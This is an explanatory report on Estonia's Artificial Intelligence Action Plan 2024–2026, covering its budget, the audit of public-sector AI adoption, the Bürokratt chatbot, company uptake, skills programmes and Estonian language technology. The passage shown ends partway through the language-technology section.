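# Estonia's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan 2024–2026

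## What is the plan, who runs it and how much money does it have?

The Artificial Intelligence Action Plan 2024–2026 is the Estonian government's third national plan for artificial intelligence (AI) and runs until 31 December 2026. It covers public bodies, companies, education and research, technology for the Estonian language, law, and computing power. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications led the drafting and published the plan in Estonian as *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026*. The plan also serves as Estonia's national AI strategy under the European Union's coordinated plan on AI, a framework for aligning member states' AI policies.

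Most of the document consists of tables. Each of the six chapters describes the state of its field, including strengths and weaknesses, sets goals, and then lists actions in rows, with columns for the result, the responsible body, the deadline and comments. If an action has a budget, it appears in the comments. For example, one row gives the Economic Ministry €160,000 and a deadline in the third quarter of 2025 to analyse how tax breaks and state support might encourage companies to invest in AI. The result listed for that action is a finished analysis, while for others it is a number to reach by the end of 2026, often with the value on 31 December 2023 as a baseline. Some rows have "ongoing" instead of a deadline, or "to be specified" instead of a sum, and the document specifies no consequences for missing a deadline.

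### What counts as a kratt

Estonian officials call an AI application a *kratt*, after a servant creature in Estonian folklore, and the national AI plans are known as Kratt plans. Other government terms also come from the word. A *kratijupp*, literally a piece of kratt, is a free software component that anyone may reuse, and Bürokratt is the state's shared chatbot.

The plan takes its formal definition of AI from the 2023 wording of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under this definition, an AI system is machine-based and, in pursuit of a stated or unstated aim, works out from its input an output, such as a prediction, text, recommendation or decision, that can affect the physical or a virtual world. AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt once in use. The Economic Ministry distinguishes AI, which can learn and adjust to new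 situations to varying degrees, from automation, which carries out particular tasks by rules that someone has fixed beforehand.

That line matters because the plan measures progress partly by counting AI solutions. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) treats the capacity to learn as the key feature of AI, and classes a system with fixed inputs and outputs that cannot adapt how it works as automation. Specialists whom the auditors interviewed doubted several entries in the government's public list of AI solutions, mainly because those systems do not learn. But the overview also includes the EU AI Act's definition, under which a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. A model that its developers train once and then leave unchanged would count as AI under the OECD and AI Act definitions, but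 might not under a strict reading of the auditors' own. Some of the disagreement about how many kratts Estonia has therefore comes from differing definitions.

### From the first plan to the third

In 2018, by the ministry's count, four Estonian public bodies had carried out a total of four AI projects. The government began work on its first AI plan that year. The 2019–2021 plan had a budget of about €10 million, and according to the National Audit Office, its main purpose was to create the basic capacity to use AI. The 2022–2023 plan had about €20 million. By then the ministry regarded AI as an unavoidable part of developing the digital state, and in the public sector it concentrated on skills, shared solutions and practical help with projects. It also worked on the data that AI needs by training data managers, developing a data management tool called RIHAKE and improving the national open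 data portal.

The current plan has at least €85 million. According to the plan, there have been more than 130 public-sector AI projects so far. It aims for wide use of AI to make e-services more personal and convenient and the state more efficient. It also places more emphasis than before on cooperation between sectors and on high-performance computing, the use of supercomputers and similar machines for heavy calculation.

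The three plans' budgets average roughly €3 million, €10 million and €28 million a year. The growth is large, but part of it may come from counting more kinds of spending. The current tables include standing costs such as the data network of universities and research institutes and Estonia's share in running EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing venture.

The plan's emphasis has also changed less than its budget. The National Audit Office found that the themes had stayed much the same from plan to plan and that some goals, such as training public employees, recur. Other goals have been delayed. Under the 2022–2023 plan, the government was to have a roadmap for shared AI infrastructure in the government cloud by September 2023. The current plan postponed the deadline by a year, but the roadmap still did not exist when the auditors reported in May 2025.

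### The White Paper above it

Unlike its predecessors, the plan is meant to carry out the longer-term goals of a parent document, the Data and Artificial Intelligence White Paper 2024–2030. The Economic Ministry's consultation draft, *Andmete ja tehisintellekti valge raamat 2024-2030*, describes the White Paper as a bridge between the government's Digital Agenda 2030 and the short action plans. The AI plan is the White Paper's first annex, and a data action plan for 2024–2025 is its second. The ministry wrote the White Paper because Estonia had no single document that covered goals, bottlenecks and activities for data and AI together. The White Paper has three parts: a state and economy that run on data, a state and society strengthened by AI, and trustworthy AI with people in control of their data.

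The Finance Ministry objected that the White Paper's legal status, and the duties that would follow from it, were unclear. The objection has some basis in the draft. The Economic Ministry places the White Paper under the Digital Agenda, one of several government development plans, but also expects it to guide all the other fields and their development plans. A ministry outside the digital field could fairly ask whether the White Paper imposed duties on it or only made recommendations.

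The Government Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, argued for central coordination. The plan lists weaknesses that support this argument. Public sector bodies do not know what others are doing and duplicate one another's work, and high-performance computing has no central strategic leadership.

### Drafting and dates

The Economic Ministry wrote the plan with the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Education and Research, the Government Office, the Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications and the Institute of the Estonian Language. The remaining ministries, universities, companies and science parks contributed and commented. The drafters also commissioned two multi-topic (omnibus) surveys of 2,150 residents in total. The questions covered people's attitudes, hopes and fears about AI, and what they expected and needed from machine translation.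 Separate interviews covered 220 specialists, experts and interested people from universities, government and business.

This consultation was broad for a country of Estonia's size. It is harder to tell how much it shaped the plan, because the Economic Ministry reports the number of participants but none of the survey results, and no row in the tables refers to those results.

An EU factsheet dates the plan's publication to January 2024, but the ministry did not send the plan out for comment until 19 February 2024, so any January version was not final. The published version names neither an approving act nor a date of approval. Two of the actions, a framework for supervising algorithms and a concept for giving people control of their data, were due in the first quarter of 2024, which ended less than six weeks after the consultation began. Those deadlines were hardly realistic unless work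 was already under way.

### The €85 million

The Economic Ministry states that the sums in the plan show funding already available and covered by the state budget, not the funding needed. On that basis, Estonia would put at least €85 million into the plan in 2024–2026. Readers can check this total against the tables, which give amounts for most of the larger actions. Several amounts are yearly, so the result depends on whether they are counted once or for all three years.

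| Chapter | Yearly sums counted once (€ million) | Yearly sums counted three times (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Public sector | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Companies | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Research, education and skills | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| Language technology | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trustworthy AI, data and law | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| High-performance computing | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Total | 84.9 | 93.9 |

(The language technology research programme, at €1.6 million a year, appears in two chapters; the table counts it under research only. Totals differ slightly from the sums of the rounded figures.)

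The first total almost exactly matches the ministry's figure, which suggests that the drafters counted each yearly amount only once, not once for each of the three years. If so, "at least" is correct, and the itemised sum for three years is nearer €94 million.

Neither total shows exactly what Estonia meant to spend on AI in those three years. Some of the money falls outside the period, because the €6 million for updating vocational training in IT runs until August 2029. It also pays for curricula and teaching materials in general. Much of the support for companies is missing from the sum. Nearly every action in the chapter on companies is run by AIRE, a centre that helps industrial firms try out AI and robotics, or by the science park Tehnopol, and the plan gives no overall budgets for their actions.

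The ministry's rule about available funding also does not hold for every row. The plan lists a budget need of €804,000 for language technology for people with disabilities, only part of which is funded. Turning Estonian speech recognition into a maintained product is listed as requiring funding, especially for upkeep and hosting. The plan does not yet specify how much money is needed to apply the EU AI Act.

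The National Audit Office gives a different total for the plan, €60 million, or "more than €60 million" in a marginal heading. It counts €12 million of this as direct funding for creating AI solutions, which matches a row in the public-sector chapter, and the rest as support such as research, education and computing. It compares the total with the €243 million planned for e-governance as a whole over the same years.

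The €85 million is the better figure for what the plan contains, because a reader can add it up row by row, whereas the auditors publish no calculation for theirs. The texts do not support a late budget cut as the explanation for the gap. The ministry's consultation draft of *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026* has the same budgets and total as the version the auditors cite, which is on the ministry's website. A narrower definition of AI spending does not obviously explain the gap either. The auditors' list of supporting activities leaves out data management, but removing those rows still leaves about €77 million.

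Funding "covered by the state budget" includes a good deal of EU money, and several rows name the EU's temporary Recovery and Resilience Facility or the European Social Fund. The National Audit Office found that EU grants fund most of the work to build AI solutions in the public sector. These grants can pay for a first version but usually cannot pay for upgrades and maintenance, so a public body may finish a project and then have no money to keep it running. The three-year total excludes much of this upkeep because it falls due later.

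### Who runs it, and who reports

The plan assigns its management to an AI steering group under the Economic Ministry, with members from ministries, other state bodies and key partners. The group can add actions and, by a majority of its members, set up working groups for particular problems. Under the draft White Paper, the Economic Ministry also expected the steering groups to update the action plans every year, so the targets were never meant to be entirely fixed. Other bodies do much of the work. For instance, the Information System Authority is responsible for Bürokratt, and the Institute of the Estonian Language for most of the language technology.

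The steering group should get an update on the actions twice a year. The groups that oversee the Digital Agenda and the national strategy for research, innovation and enterprise should get one once a year, and the public at least once a year. The ministry was also to keep the indicators on its website up to date, and an analysis of the actions and their results is due after the plan period ends.

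The National Audit Office wrote on 30 May 2025 that the Economic Ministry had not yet prepared any reports on the implementation of the AI strategies. The plan was then seventeen months old and the two earlier ones had ended, so the ministry had drafted its third plan without an implementation report on either of the first two. The ministry may not have broken its own rules, because the plan requires "overviews", and a presentation to the steering group or at a public meeting might satisfy that wording. But a presentation gives outsiders little to check. The government's public list of AI solutions was not much help either, since nobody had updated its data for two to three years at the time of the audit.

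In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (the Justice and Digital Ministry) took over government AI policy from the Economic Ministry. This should have simplified some actions, because one ministry was now responsible for work that the plan had split between the Economic Ministry and the Ministry of Justice, namely the preparations for the EU AI Act, the algorithm transparency standard and the guidance on AI risks. It also moved the plan away from the ministry that had designed it, set its targets and failed to report on its predecessors. The new ministry will presumably do the analysis due after 2026, and will have to reconstruct the first year from the Economic Ministry's files.

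In January 2026 the Prime Minister also launched an AI programme called Eesti.ai, with 15 projects. The White Paper runs until 2030, four years after the end of the action plan written to carry it out.

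## How does the plan try to spread AI in public bodies, and what has come of it?

Public bodies get nearly half of the plan's money. The Economic Ministry's two headline targets for them are to have 300 solutions with an AI component in use across the public sector by 31 December 2026, up from a baseline of 130, and to have 85 public bodies adopt AI by the same date, up from 60. The wider aims are to cut officials' manual work, improve public services and make the public sector a world leader in using AI.

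Public bodies with AI had an average of just over two AI solutions each at the plan's baseline, and the targets imply an average of three and a half. The ministry was therefore relying more on these bodies to add solutions than on other bodies to adopt AI for the first time.

The baseline is weak because the plan uses its figures inconsistently. Elsewhere, the plan gives 130 as the number of AI projects that public bodies had carried out. That is not necessarily the number of solutions in use, because some projects end as trials and agencies later switch some systems off. The plan also gives two figures for the number of bodies, 60 in the chapter on the public sector and more than 65 in the introduction. With the higher figure, the planned increase is fewer than 20 bodies instead of 25.

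### Where the €41.6 million goes

Four budget lines take nine-tenths of the public-sector chapter's €41.6 million.

| Action | Intended result | Deadline | Budget (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project funding | Flexible and sufficient money for AI projects | Q1 2025 | 12.0 |
| Competence centre | Support for public bodies that develop and use AI | 2025–2026 | 9.8 |
| AI implementation plans | At least 70 bodies have a plan and have carried it out | Q4 2026 | 9.7 |
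| Bürokratt | 100 bodies and 180 connected services | Q4 2026 | 5.8 |
| People responsible for AI | At least one in every ministry | Q4 2025 | 1.582 |
| Shared infrastructure on the government cloud | A roadmap, then construction | Q3 2024 for the roadmap | 0.8 |
| Assessments of data science skills | At least 10 bodies a year | Q4 2025 | 0.7 |
| Advice on AI projects | At least 30 bodies a year | Ongoing | 0.54 |
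| Training and guides | At least 500 managers and staff a year | Q4 2025 | 0.28 |
| Four smaller analyses, concepts and pilots | Finished documents and trials | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | 0.425 |

The €12 million in project funding comes to about €70,000 for each of the 170 additional solutions needed to reach the target of 300. That might pay for adapting an existing component, but it is little for a new system that has to work with an agency's old databases. The ministry lists outdated information systems among the public sector's weaknesses, along with a tendency to build what is easy and has little effect. The target does nothing to discourage that tendency, since a small tool counts as much as a large one.

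The implementation plans are meant to get public bodies to choose projects more deliberately. Each of the 70 bodies would decide where AI could help and then carry out its plan, with about €139,000 available per body on average. A named person in each ministry would be responsible for AI.

The ministry was to agree by mid-2024 on how a centre of excellence would work, and then to run a competence centre that brings together public bodies, companies and research institutions. The competence centre is the second-largest budget line in the chapter. It is harder to assess because its stated result is only that public bodies have received support, with no number attached, so almost any activity would meet it. The much cheaper advice service has a clearer target of 30 bodies a year. Its staff help agencies map their work processes, test ideas, prepare procurements and find funding, and they run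 hackathons and a mentoring programme.

Reusable components are meant to save agencies from building the same thing twice. By the time of the plan, developers had produced more than 60 of these components, called *kratijupid*, and public bodies had reused several of them repeatedly. Examples include a tool that removes personal details from text and a translation engine from the University of Tartu. But the ministry found that the components become outdated quickly and that only a few are easy to reuse. It therefore planned to draw up a concept for central AI services by mid-2024 and base the budget on it. A central service partly avoids the problem of outdated components because one operator keeps a single copy up to date for everyone, but it needs permanent funding.

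Training is the cheapest of the main measures. If the €280,000 covers 500 people in each of three years, that is less than €190 a person, and it must also pay for written guides. This is enough for short courses, but it will not produce many of the specialists whom the plan describes as scarce and whom companies also want to hire.

The shared infrastructure was already late when the plan began. It is meant to give agencies computing power through the government cloud, so that they do not each buy their own. The National Audit Office reported that the roadmap was still at the analysis stage and that it was unclear whether the analysis would lead to real solutions. The delay had probably done little harm by then, because most AI systems in public bodies did not need special hardware, and the auditors did not consider infrastructure a significant obstacle. Of the 48 bodies in their survey, 25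 used their existing IT systems for AI, 19 used other cloud services and 11 used the government cloud, where the main AI application was Bürokratt. Larger models would need more powerful hardware, and the auditors found that organisations often lacked the money for high-performance computing.

### What the auditors counted

The National Audit Office sent its questionnaire to 58 organisations, including ministries, agencies, constitutional institutions and state foundations, and 48 answered. The auditors also studied the national strategies and interviewed officials at eleven institutions between July and December 2024. They completed the work on 17 December 2024 and published it on 30 May 2025.

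Researchers began with the government's public list of AI solutions, which had more than 130 entries from 53 public-sector organisations. Health had the most entries, 27, followed by the economy with 19. The list was two to three years out of date, and it included solutions that agencies had stopped using and systems that experts did not regard as AI.

The survey's figure was much lower. Twenty of the 48 bodies had built AI solutions, and fewer than 30 were in active use. Some have substantial uses. The Agricultural Registers and Information Board uses satellite data to detect whether farmers have mown their fields. The Tax and Customs Board uses models to look for fraudulent VAT refunds and undeclared labour taxes. The Unemployment Insurance Fund has a tool called OTT that estimates how likely a client is to find work within six months and which factors matter most.

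Even the figure of 30 is uncertain. In the body of the overview, it is the number of solutions in active use. In the summary, it is roughly the number that the responding bodies had created, most of which were still being tested. If the summary is right, far fewer than 30 were in regular use. The auditors concluded that most solutions did not yet bring significant savings, better services or faster decisions. The builders were more positive. Of the 20, 19 named a lighter workload for staff as a benefit, but only nine named lower costs.

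The list and the survey counted different things, so the gap between them does not mean that 100 of the 130 solutions had disappeared. The list gathers projects from many years, including some that public bodies carried out with partners, whereas the survey counted only what was in use. The survey's 48 respondents also include no municipalities, universities or hospitals, and not the Police and Border Guard Board, which uses Bürokratt. The list lacks recent systems. The plan dates its baseline of 130 to 31 December 2023, but the figure matches a list whose data probably ended in 2021 or 2022. The number of solutions in use at the end of 2023 could therefore be lower than 130, because some were no longer used, but newer systems and those in bodies outside the survey could bring it closer to 130 than the survey suggests.

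The survey is better evidence of the conditions at the plan's start than of its effects, because the auditors saw only the plan's first year. The competence centre was to operate in 2025 and 2026, the project funding had a deadline in early 2025, and the 70 implementation plans were not due until the end of 2026.

Thirty-seven of the 48 bodies surveyed had no strategy, action plan or objectives for AI. At most 11 had any of these, so the target of 70 required most of the public sector to start from nothing. Coordination has since moved partly outside the plan. Luukas Ilves took on public-sector adoption in the council of the Eesti.ai programme from October 2026, three months before the plan ends, according to *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026) in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости.

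Data was a bigger obstacle than computing power. Thirty-eight bodies rated the quality of their data as satisfactory or poor, and a third of respondents did nothing to assess or improve it. Of the 20 bodies that had built AI, 16 named data quality as an obstacle, 13 named funding and 12 a lack of technical knowledge. Half also named legal restrictions, mainly on the use of personal data. The auditors gave the example of health care, where doctors enter much of the patient information as free text. Software cannot easily compare such records unless doctors use agreed formats and terms.

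Meanwhile, officials in 41 public bodies had started using ready-made foreign AI tools. ChatGPT was the most common, used at some point by 35 bodies, followed by Microsoft's Copilot with 17. But 33 bodies had no internal rules on using such tools correctly and safely. The auditors warned that without rules, employees do not know what they may do, and confidential data could leak.

The second headline target is for 85 bodies to adopt AI, but the plan does not specify whether buying chatbot licences counts as adoption. If it does, 41 of the 48 respondents already qualified in 2024, and the target would be easy to reach. If a body has to put its own solution into use, only 20 respondents came close to qualifying.

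### Bürokratt

The state's shared chatbot is the easiest part of the chapter to follow because it has its own targets, intermediate deadlines and budget. Its vision paper appeared in February 2020, according to the OECD's *Burokratt* (2025). Agencies already had chatbots at the time, but these were laborious to run, according to a case study from Apolitical, a network for public servants, because staff had to teach each one a fixed set of questions and answers and then keep updating it by hand.

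Bürokratt was to replace these separate bots with a network. A person could ask a question on any agency's website without knowing which agency was responsible, and the network would pass it to the right one. An undated official description, *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade*, says that users type questions into a chat window and that a customer service employee can take over if the chatbot cannot answer. The developers also want people to use services in the chat, such as checking the status of a document, submitting an application or seeing the data that the state holds about them.

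Bürokratt can answer questions about one agency more easily than it can pass them to another, which requires it to recognise the subject, choose the right recipient among many agencies and protect any personal data in the text. Under the plan, the Information System Authority (RIA) was to automate the routing of enquiries within an agency by mid-2024 and between agencies by the end of that year, each with at least 90% accuracy. It was also to connect a general language model by mid-2024 and a tool for anonymising text by early 2025. By the end of 2026, 100 bodies should be using Bürokratt, up from a baseline of eight, and 180 services should be connected, up from six.

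Uptake has been far slower than planned. The National Audit Office found ten bodies using Bürokratt, after the state had spent more than €6 million on developing it. *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* gives 11. The ministry's action table for 2025–2026 set a lower, more realistic aim of 18 bodies and 20 services by the end of 2025. Even if the ministry had met it, 82 more bodies and 160 more services would have had to join in the plan's final year, which put the original targets practically out of reach.

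Slow uptake also raises the cost per public body. Divided among ten users, €6 million is about €600,000 each. With 100 users it would be about €60,000, which is the financial argument for a shared system. But public bodies have less reason to join while the platform can do little.

Language models at first made that problem worse, though they later began to help. When the plan appeared, the Economic Ministry reported that agencies were strongly interested in Bürokratt, but that a year of rapid progress in generative AI had considerably raised their expectations of it. A chatbot with prepared answers looked old-fashioned beside ChatGPT, and an agency could reasonably wait for a better version instead of having staff train the existing one.

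The better version uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches an agency's own material for passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Employees no longer have to predict every question. Markko Liutkevičius (2025), who headed RIA's AI and innovation unit, reported in September 2025 that this version was running around the clock on one agency's website and that more than ten others were testing it, with very good feedback. That was more than a year after the plan's deadline for connecting a language model. The wider network was still under development, although the team had found an anonymisation method that worked.

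Liutkevičius presented the restriction to agencies' own data as a way to avoid hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model states as fact. It should reduce them considerably, but it cannot correct an outdated web page, and a model can still misread an accurate one. The new design requires agencies to keep their information in order instead of writing answers, and the survey suggests that many are not good at this.

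In November 2026 the Justice and Digital Ministry published ratings of the most widely used AI applications. It advised Estonian agencies, companies and residents not to use three of them under any circumstances and put Bürokratt on its yellow list, the business daily Äripäev reported in *Ministeerium* (2026). Silver Traat, head of RIA's AI and innovation department, replied that a yellow rating did not mean a solution was unsafe or forbidden. Still, a cautionary rating from the ministry in charge of AI policy is unlikely to help recruit the remaining agencies.

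RIA has meanwhile moved on to more ambitious systems. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page, updated in June 2026, describes Aruait, a project to develop the rules and technology that public bodies would need to use autonomous AI assistants securely. These assistants would carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and would depend on the same connections to public services that have been slow to come to Bürokratt.

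### Why projects stall after the pilot

Bürokratt at least has a permanent owner. A typical AI project in a single agency has only a grant, often from the EU, that runs out once the first version is ready. Somebody still has to pay for hosting, security updates, corrections, and retraining the model when the data or the law changes. These costs compete with the agency's other expenses in the state budget.

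The National Audit Office found that agencies no longer used or developed many of the solutions on the list of 130. The auditors wrote that without money for upkeep, a solution stagnates and gradually becomes unusable. Seven bodies had also abandoned planned solutions because they lacked funds and expertise. In a few other cases, the data was too sensitive or the model too imprecise, or ordinary automation turned out to be cheaper.

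The Economic Ministry's own list of weaknesses includes project-based work with unreliable funding for upkeep, and the loss of knowledge when employees leave. The ministry also observes that people often run AI projects on top of their normal duties and lose sleep as a result. Yet the €12 million budget row covers carrying out projects and bringing them into use, with no mention of upkeep. The headline target also leaves out upkeep, since it counts the new tools agencies launch but not the useful old ones they keep running.

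The auditors advised settling the purpose and running costs at the outset, and building a solution only if its benefits would at least cover the cost of creating and maintaining it. This would probably reduce the number of projects and might make the target of 300 harder to reach, but it might also leave the state with more AI that works.

In the plan's last year, on 18 May 2026, the Minister of Justice and Digital Affairs issued a regulation that provides the basis for new state grants for AI and privacy technologies. The National Library was among the applicants, as its application form, *Taotlusvorm* (2026), shows. The library had used AI before. The auditors listed Vesta, a chatbot it has since given up, and Marta, a tool that tags articles automatically. The grants can help such institutions build new tools, but they will ease the upkeep problem only if they cover running costs or if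 the agencies' regular budgets grow to match.

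## What does the plan do for companies, skills, research, language technology and computing?

The state can order its own agencies to act, but companies, universities and schools make their own decisions, so the plan mostly offers them advice, training, data and computing power. The Economic Ministry still set a bold goal that 26% of companies should use AI to increase their value added by 2026, and 75% by 2030. Its starting point was the EU's 2023 figures, which showed that 5.2% of Estonian companies used at least one AI technology.

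Those figures leave out companies with fewer than ten employees, which make up about 94% of companies in Estonia. They also measure only whether a company uses AI, not whether it earns anything from it, so they cannot fully show whether the goal, as the ministry worded it, has been met.

Estonia's 2030 goal is stricter than the similar EU goal, which is for 75% of companies to use at least one of cloud services, big data or AI. Statistics Estonia (2025) found that 61% of companies paid for cloud services and 22% used AI, so Estonia was fairly close to the EU's target but far from its own.

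### AIRE and Tehnopol

AIRE (AI & Robotics Estonia) runs most of the plan's actions for companies. It opened in 2022 as Estonia's member of a European network of digital innovation hubs. It first assesses whether AI or robotics would suit a manufacturer's problem. If the idea looks promising but risky, researchers from partner universities help build and test a solution in a demonstration project before the company invests in it. AIRE then helps the company find money for full-scale use.

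Tehnopol gives companies €15,000 to €50,000 for a pilot project, and they must add their own money. Half of the pilots are for manufacturers and half for service companies in the state's priority research fields. Tehnopol also runs an accelerator, a short programme that helps start-up teams develop an AI product.

| Measure | Run by | Target for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital maturity assessments | AIRE | 200 |
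| Feasibility assessments for AI | AIRE | 145 |
| Feasibility assessments for robotics | AIRE | 35 |
| Demonstration projects | AIRE | 38 |
| Company employees trained in AI | AIRE | 220 |
| AI pilot projects | Tehnopol | 15 |
| Teams that complete the accelerator | Tehnopol | 20 |
| AI companies that raise private capital | Both | 20 |

Measures of this size could not have raised the national rate by much. Going from 5.2% to 26% is a rise of about 21 percentage points. If every AI feasibility assessment, demonstration project, pilot and accelerator team brought AI to a different company that had none before, there would be 218 new users. That would produce a 21-point rise only if Estonia had about 1,050 companies with ten or more employees, and it has several thousand. The actual number of new users would be lower, because a feasibility assessment often leads to a demonstration project in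 the same company, and many start-ups are too small for the survey.

The investment target also looks optimistic. The ministry expects 20–30% of accelerator participants to attract private capital a year after the programme, which would be four to six of 20 teams. Most of the 20 companies in the target would therefore have to come from AIRE's clients or earlier rounds of the accelerator.

Some of AIRE's clients are large, so it may matter more than one would expect from its client numbers. An annex to the Estonian Academy of Sciences' minutes of November 2025 (Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, 2025) puts their combined turnover at about €2.6 billion, or 15% of all manufacturing turnover. It also lists 61 demonstration projects, which led to five spin-off companies and 14 technologies that could be used more widely. The 61 may include projects from before 2024, so AIRE had not necessarily passed the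 plan's target of 38.

According to the same annex, clients' digital maturity rose by 31% between 2021 and 2025. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of that rise AIRE caused, since companies that seek advice on AI are probably keener to modernise than most. Sector figures do not settle the question either. OSKA, a programme that studies Estonia's future labour needs, found that AI use grew quickly between 2024 and 2025 in the kinds of industry AIRE serves (machinery, metalworking, electronics, wood and paper), but grew fastest in education and entertainment, which are not the kinds it serves.

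### Company adoption since 2023

In the OECD's 2026 assessment of the Estonian economy, Russo, Mollins and Rispal report that 23.4% of companies used AI in 2025, up from around 14% a year earlier and above the EU average of 20%. Their figure comes from Eurostat data and is slightly higher than Statistics Estonia's 22%.

Most of this growth matched a rise across the EU, where the average went from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat's results. If Estonia had gained only as many points as the EU average, it would have reached about 17%. The other six or so points would come from factors particular to Estonia, including state support, a large IT sector and a low starting point. Russo and colleagues think ready-made generative AI was probably important, because companies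 no longer need specialists or a large investment to start using AI.

Estonia needed 2.6 to 4 more percentage points to reach its goal of 26% in 2026, depending on the 2025 figure used. Judging by increases in nearby countries, it very likely got there. The share of companies using AI rose by 6.3 points in Latvia, to 18.5%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). It rose by 11 points in Germany, to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and by 17 points in Finland, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Even Latvia's increase would take Estonia past its goal. Reaching the 75% goal for 2030 would require about ten points a year from 2025, slightly more than Estonia gained that year,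 which no longer seems as far-fetched as it would have in 2023.

Russo and colleagues found that Estonian companies use AI mainly in marketing, sales and administration. They generally trail the EU in using it for production, logistics and research, and the gap is widest among large companies. About 53% of large companies use AI, compared with a third of medium-sized and a fifth of small ones. These rates are higher than in the EU for small and medium-sized companies but slightly lower for large ones.

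A company counts as a user even if only a few employees have a chatbot. KPMG surveyed Estonian companies with a turnover of at least €5 million whose employees use AI, and in 69% of them only a limited part of the workforce used it, according to The Baltic Times' *Survey* (2026). The ministry may therefore meet its goal well before AI has much effect on output. That matters because Estonia's labour productivity fell from around 89% of the EU average in 2021 to 79% in 2025, according to the OECD.

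Russo and colleagues recommend more demonstration projects in manufacturing, logistics and other traditional industries, cheaper access to computing for small companies, and help with organising company data. AIRE already does roughly this on a smaller scale. They also note that AIRE's results still need systematic evaluation.

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL), which helped draft the plan, put more weight on finance. In its March 2026 proposals, it asked for technology loans or risk-sharing schemes to help companies bring AI into their everyday processes (ITL, 2026). For small companies, it wants reusable solutions for each industry, with a clear estimate of the return. It would judge success by productivity, automation and value added instead of the number of projects. ITL's members sell AI systems and would gain from such support, but its point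 about measurement is sound, because all four main indicators in the plan's chapter on companies count assessments, projects or teams.

### Skills and the AI Leap

The largest training programme in the plan has a budget of €5.25 million and should train 1,100 IT specialists by the end of 2026, at roughly €4,800 each. It covers AI alongside software development, information security and data analysis. A second programme, worth €1 million, was to give 500 managers of small and medium-sized companies practical training by the end of 2025. They would learn where automation, robots and digital tools could benefit their companies and how to protect company data. The Recovery Facility pays for both programmes.

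The first target, 1,100 people, is a reasonable size for the labour market. The OECD assessment cites an OSKA forecast that Estonia will need 40,200 IT specialists in 2027, 16.7% more than in 2024. That is about 5,750 more people, and close to a quarter of them, some 1,400, should come from retraining. The plan would cover about three-quarters of that number. The Economic Ministry also observed that many managers do not know how data and AI could make their companies more money. The programme for managers addresses this, but its 500 places will reach only a small share of them.

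For the general public, the ministry budgeted €400,000 for an awareness programme and €170,000 for campaigns in 2025 and 2026, with a survey after each campaign to measure its effect. Another €1.2 million was for a programme for companies and educational institutions, and €1.48 million was for adding IT retraining modules in at least five other fields.

The plan was much vaguer about schools. Teachers were to get webinars, courses and guidance on AI by the end of 2024, but responsibility for the training was still under negotiation when the ministry published the plan. A contract of about €500,000 for AI tools for pupils and teachers was also still being negotiated. One of the ministry's wider aims was a personal AI assistant that would analyse each pupil's results and adapt the teaching.

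AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), a programme that the plan does not mention, has since taken on much of this work. It began in September 2025 as a partnership between the state and private companies. Its name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. According to Russo and colleagues, a pilot gave 20,000 upper-secondary students access to AI learning tools, and 4,700 teachers completed training. One of the tools is an Estonian version of ChatGPT Edu that developers are training to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it.

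By 2027 AI Leap should reach about 58,000 students and 5,000 teachers. These numbers measure only access. Researchers at the University of Tartu are studying the programme's long-term effects, including whether students learn more. AI Leap clearly serves the plan's aims for education, but its reach does not show that the plan's own actions for schools succeeded.

### Three research centres, money for one

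The plan's research goal is for Estonia to have three top-level AI research centres, but it sets no deadline and does not define "top-level". The only large sum for such a centre is in another chapter, on trustworthy AI and law, where the ministries set aside €7.5 million to help found a centre of excellence by mid-2025. That centre is meant to develop skills and tools for human-centred and trustworthy AI, for companies and public bodies. For other centres, the Economic Ministry mentions an application to Horizon, the EU's research programme.

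Estonian researchers start from a good position. Russo and colleagues count 292 AI publications credited to Estonia in 2024, up from 18 in 2015. Output per person is above the OECD average, and citations are just above it. But they found only one AI-related patent application in 2022–2023, which they attribute partly to weak links between universities and other sectors.

The ministry had identified much the same problem. Research institutions have more reason to do basic research than the applied work companies need, and short projects make it hard to keep a strong team together. There are also too few lecturers and too little money to hire leading researchers from abroad. A centre funded for several years could help with most of this, but researchers would still have an incentive to publish instead of working with companies. ITL wants universities to change that by giving academics career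 credit for work with companies.

### Data and models for a small language

Language models learn from text, and there is far less text in Estonian than in English. A model trained on little Estonian makes more mistakes in the language and is less reliable on Estonian law, history and daily life. It can also cost more to run in Estonian. Software splits text into short pieces before a model processes it, and if those pieces were chosen to suit English, the same sentence needs more of them in Estonian. Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, so foreign developers have little commercial reason to fix these problems.

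The Economic Ministry therefore treats language technology as a public responsibility and gives most of the work to the Institute of the Estonian Language. The main targets are unusually specific.

| Indicator | Baseline, end of 2023 | Target, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good-quality Estonian text collected | 4 billion words | 15 billion words |
| Quality Estonian corpus | 2.6 billion words | 7 billion words |
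| Translation directions supported | 6 | 14 |
| Public bodies using the state's translation service | 0 | 20 |
| Public bodies using speech recognition | 3 | 30 |

A corpus is text that specialists have selected and prepared for research or training. A translation direction runs one way, so Estonian to Finnish and Finnish to Estonian count as two. The translation service, Tõlkevärav, had a first working version by the end of 2023, and the institute had €626,000 for the service's next stage. Smaller sums were for an automatic proofreader and for connecting a grammar checker to Microsoft, Google and government systems.

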